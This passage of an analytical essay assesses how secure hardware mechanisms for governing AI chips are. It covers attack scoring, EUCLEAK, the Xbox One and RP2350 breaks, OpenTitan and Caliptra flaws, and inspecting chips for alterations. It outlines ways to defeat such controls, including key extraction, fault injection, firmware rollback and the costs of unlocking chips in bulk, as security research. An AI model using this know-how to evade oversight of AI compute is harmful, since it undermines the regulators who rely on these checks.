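Suppose the owner of an AI chip measures its electromagnetic emissions to extract the key that the chip uses to sign its location reports. An expert needs more than a month, fewer than ten chips, and equipment costing €10,000 to €200,000 to develop the attack. A competent technician can then repeat it on another chip in less than a day. The table shows ratings for this attack on a published design and on a confidential one whose critical documents the attacker has to obtain. The last column covers an attacker who instead reverse-engineers the confidential design, which requires a second kind of expert and more expensive tools.

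| | Published design | Critical documents needed | Confidential design, reverse-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | | | |
| More than a month | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expertise | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fewer than ten chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Exploitation** | | | |
| Less than a day | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Technician's expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
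| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer than ten chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **28** | **26** |
| **Class** | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | Moderate |

The points come from the February 2025 draft of version 2 of the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) put version 2 into force that December.

Secrecy raises the chip's rating by one class, and it would do at least as much for most attacks, because six extra points lift any score from 10 to 30 into a higher class. But the laboratory has to score the easiest route, so the confidential design scores 26 rather than 28, and secrecy can add no more points than reverse engineering the design would.

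Secrecy also usually counts only once. If the attacker needed critical documents again during exploitation, the score would rise by another 5 points to 33, which would put the chip in the top class. ENISA calls this unusual, because the first attacker's instructions normally contain everything the second one needs. A defence that made each repetition take more than a month would add 5 points to the published design's score and, unlike secrecy, would keep its value after a leak. With both that defence and the critical documents, the score would be 33.

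ENISA is equally strict about shared keys. If the first attacker finds a master key that every chip contains, exploitation normally scores zero. If each card has its own key and the issuer cancels it within days of a reported loss, even a week-long attack may be impractical. An AI chip's owner wouldn't report it lost, so a regulator would need some other way to learn which keys to cancel.

The rules allow published designs, but a design like OpenTitan, an open root of trust, has to get its points from something other than secrecy.

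### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, September 2024) describes an attack on security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. Roche works at NinjaLab, a small French security company. The flaw was in Infineon's confidential cryptographic library and went unnoticed through 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels of testing.

The library produces digital signatures with a common method called ECDSA. For each signature the chip chooses a random number k and calculates

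s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where d is the private key, h comes from the message, and r and N are public. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get the key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

The time Infineon's chip took to calculate k⁻¹ depended on k, and the differences showed in its electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had tried to hide k by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, the same length as TEA1's shortened key.

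Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites. The attack takes a few minutes of measurements on the opened device, then about a day of computing, which he thinks more work could cut to under an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, not counting an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000, which he doubts he needed.

Secrecy made the work much slower. The YubiKey doesn't let anyone choose or read its keys, so Roche bought a smartcard with a similar Infineon chip on which he could run his own programs. He then had to deduce how the library worked from the card's emissions. He began in early 2022, took long breaks, gave up in the summer of 2023, and tried again in 2024. Once the attack worked on the card, adapting it to the YubiKey took only 15 days. As with TETRA's radios, studying the most accessible product revealed a design that other products shared.

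EUCLEAK scores about 22 points on ENISA's table, or 24 if the evaluator adds two for finding the similar card, which is roughly the same as the attack on the published design above. It required an expert, a lot of time and specialised equipment, but no confidential documents. Most of the affected chips were certified to resist attacks up to the top class, which starts at 31 points. EUCLEAK's score is approximate, but it is well below that threshold.

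The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw took almost seven person-years in total if each involved even one person-month of testing, though only part of that time would have gone to the library. ENISA's rules require laboratories to consider a catalogue of known attacks and encourage them to look for new ones. Roche believes nobody had previously published a side-channel attack on this way of calculating k⁻¹. Laboratories that work from the same list can all miss the same flaw, so 80 evaluations provide much less assurance than 80 independent attempts would.

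Publishing Infineon's library might not have exposed the flaw sooner. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that says LibreSSL, an open-source library, used the same algorithm because it was supposed to resist side channels. The paper describes the method as safe, since no attack on it was known. Still, anyone who read Infineon's code would have seen the 32-bit number and could have asked whether it was long enough. Publication would also have saved Roche much of the two years he spent. He reported what he found, but a malicious attacker would have been saved the same time.

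Infineon had a working fix about three months after Roche reported the flaw, but most chips in use can't receive a new library. Infineon offered Roche a repaired chip to test. He declined because he would have struggled to confirm the repair without the source code, and he left that work to the licensed laboratories. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched new devices to its own library. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how NCC Group, a security company, later reproduced the attack.

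Roche still recommends using a YubiKey, because a thief has to get hold of the device and few people will face such an attack. This gives a regulator little reassurance, since the owner of an AI chip always has physical access to it. If each chip took an hour to open and measure, extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would take 10,000 hours, or five people working for a year. Their wages would be small compared with the $300 million the chips might cost. A location check that relied on such keys would then be unreliable. This particular attack would not work against Petrie's operating licence, because the chip holds no private key.

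### IBM's bank modules

Banks protect their most important keys in larger devices, and the US government rates these under a standard called FIPS 140. At level 4, the highest, the casing must detect a break-in and erase the keys. Petrie and Aarne found four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about how its casing detects tampering, and nobody has publicly broken any of the four. Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear whether the devices would withstand an attack by a state. An AI chip would also need an enclosure that lets out far more heat.

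They mention in a footnote that somebody broke an older IBM device. The best-known attack of this kind was on the IBM 4758, the first device of its type to reach level 4, and it left the casing intact. The device's physical defences were fairly well documented. The University of Cambridge website *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes four overlapping layers of zigzag conductors in a plastic sheet, embedded in a similar plastic so that scraping it away would probably break a conductor. Other sensors erased the keys if the device became too cold or was exposed to radiation. In November 2001 the website reported no known physical attack on the device, although IBM's engineers had published papers on its design and protection. Its record against physical attack was therefore due at least partly to defences that worked even when attackers knew about them.

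The attack used the software that banks ran on the device to protect cash-machine PINs. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, found that using the software's commands in an unintended way revealed the encryption keys. A dishonest employee with one particular permission needed 10 to 20 minutes with the device, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. A tamper-proof casing could not prevent this because the flaw was in the specification of the commands, which IBM had published in a manual.

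IBM released a fix by February 2002, about three months after the researchers publicised the attack. The new version also fixed some unrelated bugs, which the researchers presumed IBM had found because the publicity led it to re-examine the code. IBM's Todd Arnold (2002) said nobody had reported a real attack by this method. Publication helped the defenders here, but only because IBM could replace the software.

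### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One games console, released in 2013, is perhaps a closer match for an AI chip than a bank module is. Microsoft wanted to stop the console's owner from running unauthorised software, and the owner could take it apart at leisure. According to Pure Xbox (2026), nobody hacked it properly for more than 12 years. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public attack on its hardware defences.

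Gaasedelen used fault injection, briefly disturbing the chip's voltage twice as the console started so that it skipped a protection and then ran his code. He could not see inside the chip and had to build new tools to follow what it was doing, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Finding the right moments took campaigns of about 100,000 to millions of restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. At ten seconds per restart, a million would take one console about four months, or ten consoles less than two weeks. The code he attacked is permanently stored in the chip, so Microsoft can't repair it. The attack works only on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*.

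Secrecy clearly slowed Gaasedelen, who would have had much less to search for if he had known the chip's internal design. But it can't explain most of the 12 years. Microsoft's earlier console, the Xbox 360, also had a confidential chip design, and it was broken years sooner by a related attack. Microsoft then designed the Xbox One so that the earlier method would not work. In 2019 one of its security engineers, Tony Chen, gave a public talk explaining how the new protections worked, and the console went unbroken for more than six years after that. The better design probably explains more of the difference between the two consoles than secrecy does.

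Attackers may also have had less reason to try, because many gamers preferred the rival PlayStation 4, though TweakTown says that numerous attempts on the Xbox One failed. People who publish their work took 12 years to break the console, but a government that wanted to unlock thousands of AI chips could assign a full laboratory and several teams from the first day.

### What an unbroken record is worth

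How long a chip goes without a public break is therefore an unreliable measure of its security. Let q be the probability that someone would have broken a breakable chip and said so by now. If nobody has reported a break, the odds that the chip is breakable are multiplied by 1 − q. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a design has a 50% chance of being breakable. If q is 90%, the absence of a reported break lowers that probability to about 9%. If q is 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%.

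For a popular games console, q may be fairly high, because hobbyists enjoy the challenge and get credit for it. It is probably much lower for level 4 modules, which are specialised and have little public documentation. It is lower still for anything that only a state has the means and motive to attack, since a state that succeeded would not disclose it. Some researchers also keep quiet, as those in Bochum did about TEA1. Roche suspected that EUCLEAK might affect some electronic passports but did not test any. He says it is "quite complicated for small independent research companies" to attack products that governments depend on, even for a demonstration.

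Nobody published an attack on this part of the library in Infineon's chips until 2024. The 14 years without a public attack were consistent with the code being secure, but any capable team with about €10,000 of equipment could have found the flaw during that time, and nobody knows whether one did.

Instead of relying on what others choose to publish, a regulator could pay several laboratories to attack a chip separately, give some of them the design, and require each to report how far it got. Public hacking contests could raise q further. If laboratories fail to break a chip after a serious attempt with full information, that is much better evidence of its security than a decade without a published break, provided they don't all work from the same list of attacks.

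Confidential evaluation would still require foreign buyers to trust a laboratory they did not choose. Governments that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates have agreed on how to evaluate products, but a Chinese company buying an American chip might reasonably doubt that a laboratory licensed by an American ally would report a hidden function that the United States wanted. Letting the buyer choose the laboratory would address that doubt, but it would also reveal the design to the attacker the secrecy was meant to stop.

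## OpenTitan and Caliptra: published designs for a root of trust

Buyers of a certified security chip can't see its design, so they have to trust a laboratory. OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust with published designs. OpenTitan's first product is a separate chip, while Caliptra is a block that chip makers build into larger processors. A governance mechanism would depend on a component like these, and Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check their mechanism for hidden surveillance or control.

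### What happens at start-up

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe how a root of trust starts a system:

1. When the power comes on, the root of trust runs a short program from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. This program loads the next piece of firmware and checks the signature on it, using a public key that is also permanently stored in the chip. It rejects versions below a stored minimum, so that nobody can reinstall an old version with a known flaw.
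3. Before running the firmware, it calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It combines the hash with a secret unique to the chip to derive new keys, so altered firmware gets different keys.
4. Each piece of firmware then checks and hashes the next one.
5. If a remote party asks what is running, the root of trust signs the hashes with a derived key. The remote party can compare them with the hashes of approved firmware.

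Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot needs no secret on the chip, only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation does need a private key, and anyone who extracts it can forge the chip's attestations. Neither relies on keeping the design secret, so a root of trust seems well suited to Kerckhoffs's principle.

Fault injection complicates this, because an attacker can disturb the chip just as it checks a signature. OpenTitan's firmware therefore repeats important checks, and it represents "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. Turning one into the other means flipping eight particular bits rather than one. An attacker who reads the source code still has to flip all eight, but can also see which checks the programmers forgot to protect.

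### OpenTitan

Google and its partners publish OpenTitan's RTL, firmware, test suites and documentation. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), contributors have made more than 29,200 changes to the code, up from 2,500 when the project became public in 2019. More than 40,000 tests run every night and exercise over 90% of the design. This is a high standard, but a test can run faulty code without revealing the fault, especially one that matters only when somebody attacks the chip.

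lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of the University of Cambridge, maintains the project. Its partners include Google, the Taiwanese chip makers Nuvoton and Winbond, and the start-ups zeroRISC and Rivos. Nuvoton began making the production chip in February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). In March 2026 Google announced that Chromebooks containing it were on sale and that it expected to use the chip in its data centres later that year. OpenTitan's own timeline also lists a version called Darjeeling, on which Rivos based a root of trust in 2025.

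OpenTitan lets a buyer take control of part of the chip, which Google presents as an advantage. The ROM checks a second program from the chip's manufacturer, and that program checks firmware signed by whoever is registered as the owner. The owner can change this firmware without asking the manufacturer. A governance mechanism would need to prevent the buyer from changing its rules. A regulator could have the manufacturer put the rules in the second program, which also limits what the owner's firmware can access, or it could register somebody other than the buyer as the owner. Either option might require little change to the published design, but its designers were planning for attackers other than the buyer.

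### Caliptra

Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) on Microsoft's website. The project publishes a specification, RTL, ROM code, firmware and test results, which any chip maker may use for free. Caliptra starts up alongside the rest of the processor, records which firmware is running and signs attestations. Version 2.0 added parts for building a complete root of trust, including a second small processor for the chip maker's own firmware.

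The complete version of Caliptra has 1,640,145 logic gates. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists them by block, and nearly a third belong to an accelerator for post-quantum cryptography. At four transistors per gate, and excluding memory, Caliptra would take up less than 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The rest of an AI chip that contained Caliptra could remain as closed as it is today.

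The four founders also control the project. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from the industry group that hosts the code, says the founders form the project's technical committee and settle major issues by a three-quarters vote. Three founders can therefore overrule the fourth. Anyone may contribute code or attend meetings, so a Chinese company could read the design and report a flaw, but all four votes belong to American companies.

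The newest version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1, released in October 2025. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from Microsoft, Google and other organisations were due to present features of version 2.2 at a conference in October 2026.

It is less clear which products contain Caliptra. Bryankel writes of "broad adoption" but names no chips. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all processors, network chips and storage controllers for their data centres. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into a server-management chip, but this is not an AI accelerator. AMD mentions a "silicon root of trust" when describing the security of its MI455X accelerator but doesn't identify the design. No one seems to have publicly confirmed that any AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra, although two of the largest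 makers of such chips help run the project.

A chip maker that adopts Caliptra can modify it. The licence doesn't require the maker to publish its changes, so the version in a chip may differ from the public one. The committee controls the use of Caliptra's name through a trademark. A regulator that relied on the design could demand more, for example that makers publish every change.

### What stays closed

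Even a chip maker that published all of its RTL would have to buy or build parts that it usually can't publish:

| Closed part | Who usually controls it | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Cell library, the ready-made circuits for basic logic operations | The foundry, which manufactures the chip and shares the library under a confidentiality agreement | Whether each cell does only what its description says |
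| Memory blocks and fuses | The foundry or a specialist supplier | Whether erased keys are really gone |
| Analogue sensors and noise source | The chip maker or a supplier | Whether the sensors react in time, and whether random numbers are unpredictable |
| Layout | The chip maker | Whether the finished circuit follows the RTL |
| Private keys | The chip maker and each chip | Whether anyone kept a copy |

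The CHIPS Alliance slides show memory, fuses and the noise source as a wrapper that the chip maker adds around Caliptra. A supplier that could predict the noise source's output might be able to work out keys that the chip generates, and an outsider could read all the published code without seeing anything wrong.

A manufacturer of OpenTitan chips can also generate its own secret values for the random constants that help scramble memory and encode the chip's internal states, and build them into the circuit. Every chip in a production run has the same constants, so anyone who extracts them from one chip knows them for the whole run, but they aren't the only protection for each chip's own keys.

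Tropic Square, a Czech company related to the hardware-wallet maker Trezor, aims to make more of a security chip's design open with TROPIC01, which stores keys and resists physical attack like the certified chips in bank cards. Trezor put TROPIC01 alongside a conventional certified chip in a wallet it announced in October 2025. This suggests that openness had not yet replaced certification, even for a company committed to open designs. A governance mechanism could also combine an open chip with a closed one so that an attacker would have to defeat both, though this would cost more.

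### Flaws found before and after manufacture

Outside research has improved OpenTitan's design. According to *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), Meza and colleagues tracked how information flows through the controller for the chip's one-time-programmable memory. They found a weakness, located its source and wrote an RTL fix, which the project accepted. Nuvoton started production at least eight months later, so the fix probably came in time for manufacture.

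*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) used formal verification, which proves properties of a circuit mathematically, to study fault injection. The researchers examined the network of gates that design software produces from the RTL and worked out how a fault in one gate would affect the output. They found critical weaknesses in an unprotected version of OpenTitan's AES encryption block, then designed countermeasures, checked them in the same way and contributed them to the project. Some of the researchers worked on OpenTitan, so the project was partly reviewing itself, but publication lets others repeat the analysis.

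Fuzzing, which feeds a design large numbers of automatically generated inputs, has so far given less direct evidence. In *Fuzzing Hardware Like Software*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2022) translated four OpenTitan blocks into software and fuzzed them, reaching more than 88% of the lines of RTL in three of the four. That figure measures how thoroughly the fuzzer searched, but a fuzzer can reach a faulty line without detecting the fault, because a circuit that gives an attacker a key usually doesn't crash.

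Other work came too late to change the first chips. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked engineering samples and production chips with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements. lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes an unusually open exercise, in which the partners published the testing framework so other laboratories could repeat the measurements. The work led to hardening measures that will benefit future production runs, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

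The institute's account of the evaluation doesn't list individual flaws. Buyers know that the laboratory found things to improve, but not how serious they were or how much protection chips already in Chromebooks lack. Withholding such details may be sensible while people use the chips. But it means an open design can come with confidential test results, which leaves its buyers in nearly the same position as buyers of a certified chip.

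For Caliptra, the best evidence comes from MacDonald and colleagues, who built an AI system that searches root-of-trust code for flaws. They describe an earlier flaw in the firmware that runs after start-up. The firmware accepted certain commands from the rest of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission or whether the memory address in the command was allowed. An attacker could use this to stop the root of trust from working, or to make it read and write memory elsewhere in the chip. On a governed chip, the attacker could be the owner, who controls most of the other software.

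To test their system, MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 security-relevant flaws that the Caliptra project had fixed in its core firmware. All were fixed after March 2026, more than two years after Caliptra 1.0. The code was about 37,000 lines long, so this is roughly one flaw per 1,100 lines. Fifteen of the flaws involved checks of permission, identity or signatures, or gaps between making a check and relying on it. Not all 34 were exploitable, because the count includes missing protections against physical attack.

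The new system then produced 64 findings that the maintainers confirmed as previously unknown and relevant to security. Of these, 37 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware, so some are probably duplicates. The other 27 came from single scans of five other pieces of code, including OpenTitan's top-level RTL and the program that its ROM starts. Nuvoton was already making OpenTitan chips by then, so fixing the RTL could help only later chips.

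Caliptra's makers can fix firmware after a chip is sold, but the fix has to reach the chip and the owner must not be able to undo it. The project gives each firmware release a security version number and raises the number when a critical fix requires it. A chip can reject firmware with a lower number than the one it has stored. Every version in the release table still has the number zero. A chip maker may set a higher number when it signs its own copy. If it doesn't, an owner might be able to exploit a known flaw by going back to an older signed release.

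### How many people look

No public figure seems to exist for how many people search either design for flaws. Google counts more than 275 contributors to OpenTitan, but this includes people who fixed a typo or wrote documentation, and leaves out anyone who read the code and found nothing to change. Bryankel lists several groups that check Caliptra: the founding companies' engineers, specialist formal verification firms, approved security reviewers and academic researchers. Most of them are paid to do so, and hobbyists seem to play little part.

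MacDonald and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how scarce qualified judges are. Three Caliptra maintainers from two organisations assessed findings without knowing which system had produced them. One assessed all 138 findings, the second 56 and the third only 9. On the 56 that more than one maintainer assessed, they agreed about half the time, which was no better than chance by the researchers' statistical measure. They disagreed mainly because one gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, and another to whether a required protection was missing.

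The researchers then re-examined the 26 disputed findings and judged 20 real. In five of the six they rejected, one maintainer had noticed an existing safeguard that another had overlooked. If maintainers can miss a safeguard, an outsider reading the code for the first time will find it hard to tell whether something is a flaw. Documentation and a clear account of the expected attacks are therefore nearly as important as the RTL.

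Still, the amount of code is manageable. The six pieces of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related project that MacDonald and colleagues scanned for new flaws contain 72,200 lines. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 722 hours, or about 18 working weeks, to read them all once. A regulator could easily pay several teams to do this for a mechanism of similar size. Finding people who would recognise a subtle flaw would be harder.

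lowRISC notes that Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's blocks (lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment*). Reviewers of one project therefore help the other, but a flaw in a shared block could affect both. If several makers of AI chips adopted Caliptra, many more people would have a reason to study it, and a single permanent flaw could open chips from all of those makers.

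### From the published design to the chip

Even if reviewers found every flaw in the published RTL, a buyer still couldn't tell whether a particular chip contains that design. Software turns the RTL into a network of cells, and other software places and connects them to produce the layout. The foundry makes masks from the layout and prints the circuit on silicon, and the manufacturer then loads keys and settings. Tampering or mistakes at any of these stages could change the chip. For example, Nasahl and colleagues warn that design software tends to remove circuits as redundant when designers had duplicated them to resist fault injection.

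Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because a chip with an altered circuit could run approved firmware and sign an accurate statement about it. Testing the chip's normal behaviour is unlikely to help either, because a hidden function could stay inactive until it receives a signal that no tester would think to send.

The direct approach is to take the chip apart and look. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips from different manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). To simulate a foundry altering the circuit, one part of the team made small changes to the original layout files after manufacture, so that they no longer matched the chips. The other part, which didn't know where the changes were, removed the upper layers of each chip, took thousands of images with an electron microscope and used software to compare each cell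 with the layout.

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one per 3,000 cells. Dust was one difficulty, because a single speck could cover a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. A cleaner laboratory and better microscopes might improve the results.

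This is encouraging for a small mechanism. Caliptra has about as many gates as the four chips had cells in total, so a comparison might produce about 500 false alarms, which experts could check by hand. At the same rate, a whole AI accelerator would produce millions. Inspectors could compare only the governance block and its connections, but an alteration elsewhere might let the owner bypass that block. Today's accelerators also have much smaller features than the 28-nanometre chip on which the searchers missed changes.

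Outsiders would also need the layout, which neither OpenTitan's nor Caliptra's published files include. With only the RTL, they would have to reconstruct the circuit from images and then work out whether it does what the RTL describes, which is a far larger task. A chip maker could show inspectors the layout in confidence, but the study assumed that the layout was trustworthy, and a maker could hide a function in it. Inspectors would therefore have to check the layout against the RTL as well as the chip against the layout. Images of cell shapes would probably also miss an alteration that changed only the chemical treatment of the silicon.

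Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can only test a sample. If every chip has the same alteration, testing one gives them a 92.5% chance of finding it, at the study's average success rate. If a supplier has altered only 1% of the chips, and misses are independent, inspectors would need to test about 320 chips for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, the samples alone would cost nearly $10 million, which is affordable for a government buying a million chips. Sampling wouldn't tell a buyer whether a particular untested chip had been altered, and it wouldn't reveal alterations that the inspectors' microscopes can't see.

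## Paying outsiders to break hardware, and using AI to find flaws

Some organisations offer bounties, cash rewards for finding flaws, to get outsiders to examine a design or attack a finished chip. Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small, cheap computers, invited people to attack a physical chip. DARPA, the US military's research agency, let people attack only the software running on new processors. Governance mechanisms need both kinds of test because a chip's owner can attack the hardware as well as the code.

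### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi released the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor for running a single device) that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot, write-once memory for keys, and detectors that halt the chip when the voltage changes suddenly. The company published the code in the boot ROM, the permanent program that runs when the chip starts, then offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a 128-bit secret from a locked chip. Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip* challenge was open to anyone and ran for 30 days. The company's partner Hextree, a hardware security company, supplied a circuit board that made the chip easier to disturb.

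Nobody won in those 30 days. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of the year, and then received four valid entries, according to its *Security through transparency*. The rules promised a single prize, but the company paid all four winners the full amount, $80,000 in total. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), an academic workshop paper by the researchers behind the attacks, describes all five.

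| Attack | Equipment | Location of the flaw | Remedy for chips already sold | Revised chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the memory's power | Well under $1,000 | Circuitry around the memory | None | Fixed |
| Voltage fault during a restart | Relatively inexpensive | Boot ROM | Switch off a restart feature | Fixed |
| Laser fault during the signature check | Under €1,000, home-made | Boot ROM | None | Fixed |
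| Two electromagnetic faults | Electromagnetic pulse tool | Boot ROM | Switch off firmware updates by USB | Fixed |
| Reading the memory with an ion beam | $400–600 an hour, rented with an operator | The memory itself | Store secrets in a different form | Not fixed |

The equipment estimates come from *Security Highlight* (2025) by Keysight, a company that tests chips. Commercial laser systems for attacking chips cost up to $150,000, but two other researchers planned to publish designs for one that costs about $500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated the cost of laser attacks, the effectiveness of its voltage detectors and the difficulty of injecting several faults in a row. A certified chip that had earned points on ENISA's scale because laser attacks needed expensive equipment would presumably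 now deserve fewer.

Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage fault during secure boot as the most common physical attack on signed firmware, and say it can work on devices that lack protection. The RP2350 had protection, and its code for receiving the restart command was hardened against faults. But later code assumed the command was valid, and skipping either of two instructions there defeated secure boot. Keysight says this is common and that 20 lines of code can easily contain 20 places where a fault would help an attacker.

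### What each attack would cost on many chips

An attacker who wants thousands of AI chips cares mostly about the cost of repeating an attack. Keysight points out that somebody could build the voltage attacks into a modchip, a small circuit that injects the fault automatically and typically costs less than $100. If developing such an attack on an AI chip cost $200,000 and each modchip cost $100, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $1.2 million, or $120 for each $30,000 chip. An AI chip draws far more power than a microcontroller and would probably need a more elaborate device, but even at $1,000 per device the total would be $10.2 million.

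The ion-beam attack is much harder to repeat. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop it and then one to two days per chip. At eight hours of equipment rental a day, extracting each key would cost about $3,200 to $9,600. The attacker also has to strip away the wiring above the memory, which destroys the chip. The attack is therefore a poor way to steal a separate key from each AI chip, since an owner who wants to fake a chip's location still needs the chip to work. If all chips shared a secret, however, an attacker could obtain it by destroying just one chip.

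Zonenberg and colleagues attacked a type of memory that many other chips use. Synopsys, which designed it, had advertised that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack or reverse engineering techniques". The attack doesn't yet recover everything, because it reads the bits in pairs and doesn't always reveal which bit of a pair is set. Raspberry Pi bought the memory as a finished block, so it couldn't have published that part of the design.

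Three of the five flaws were in the boot ROM code that Raspberry Pi had published, and publication probably helped people find them. The other two were in hardware. Aedan Cullen, working independently, found the power flaw by examining the chip's circuitry through a microscope and reading datasheets and patents. For this chip at least, keeping the circuit unpublished delayed him by less than five months.

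### Chips already sold

Raspberry Pi announced a revised chip in the summer of 2025, nearly a year after launching the original and about six months after publishing the attacks. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the company replaced the boot ROM and repaired the circuitry around the memory by changing only some of the wiring layers. It stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold chips from distributors. But it had already sold more than half a million boards containing the RP2350, and other companies had built the chip into their own products.

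Nobody can update the boot ROM on those chips. Two of the attacks have no remedy on them, and the remedies for the others require each product's maker to switch something off or store its keys differently. A product maker that wants to protect its firmware has a reason to do this, but an AI chip owner who wants to escape a governance mechanism does not.

When a reader suggested that Raspberry Pi's policy amounted to publicising exploits, Eben Upton, who runs the company, agreed and added that "the optimum strategy may vary over time" as more devices with serious flaws come into use. His company had tried to find the flaws early, before customers relied on the chip for much. Finding flaws early is about the best a chip maker can do after manufacture, but it might not be enough for an AI chip, because large customers may install tens of thousands of a new chip within months.

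Attracting people to test an AI chip would also be harder. An experimenter who ruins ten RP2350s loses about $11, whereas ten AI chips would cost $300,000. A maker could lend chips to selected teams, or build the governance logic into a cheap test chip and let anyone attack that. But attackers could also use the test chip to practise for the real one, as Roche practised on a smartcard before attacking the YubiKey, and the test results might not carry over to an AI chip made with a more advanced process. No maker of AI chips seems to have publicly offered a prize for extracting a key from one of its accelerators.

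### FETT: 13,000 hours on four designs

DARPA's programme, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), ran from July to October 2020. Four teams had designed processors to block common software attacks in hardware. They came from Lockheed Martin, the University of Michigan, MIT, and the University of Cambridge with the research institute SRI International. DARPA put emulated versions online, using reprogrammable chips in Amazon's data centres, and paid for successful attacks on the software running there, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty*. Participants had no physical access to the chips, so FETT didn't test fault injection or other physical attacks.

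Testers also had to be vetted. Most belonged to an existing group run by the security company Synack. Over 500 other people registered for a qualifying contest, and only 24 earned a fast route into the group (DARPA (2020)). At the launch, a US Defense Department official said the department had to "move away from cybersecurity via obscurity", but the programme was still much less open than Raspberry Pi's.

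DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 testers spent over 13,000 hours on the SSITH hardware and found ten flaws, seven critical and three high-severity. That is about 22 hours per tester and 1,300 hours per flaw. The SSITH teams fixed four flaws during the contest, although DARPA gives the number as three elsewhere. Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* describes one case in which a tester stole a password program from a protected area by attacking the firmware that guarded it.

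At least some testers could read the source code. The most successful one says in Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top* that he began by reviewing MIT's open-source code. He says the Cambridge and SRI design, called CHERI, was also open source and had "a massive amount of code available to review". He describes four flaws in MIT's design and two ways past CHERI's protections. If DARPA counted each of these separately, he found six of the ten. He doesn't mention having source code for the other two designs.

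Reading the code may just have made the open designs' flaws easier to find, so the results don't show that those designs were less secure. FETT does show that the number of testers is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. Hundreds of people searched for an average of 22 hours each, while one who read the code carefully for months found many flaws. All the flaws he found were in firmware, libraries or the operating system. A governance mechanism with well-designed circuits could likewise fail if the code around those circuits is wrong.

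The 13,000 hours are a rare real-world measure of the outside testing that matters in Anderson's model. They average about 3,250 hours for each of the four designs, which is useful but only about as much as two engineers work in a year.

### What a working bypass is worth

A $20,000 prize doesn't cover the cost of this kind of work. Marius Muench, one of the RP2350 winners, called his attack "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Suppose an expert spends 500 hours, values each hour at $100, and has a one in four chance of winning. The effort costs $50,000, but the expected prize is $5,000. The prize would have to be $200,000 to break even at those odds. Muench and the others presumably took part mainly because they enjoyed it and could publish the results.

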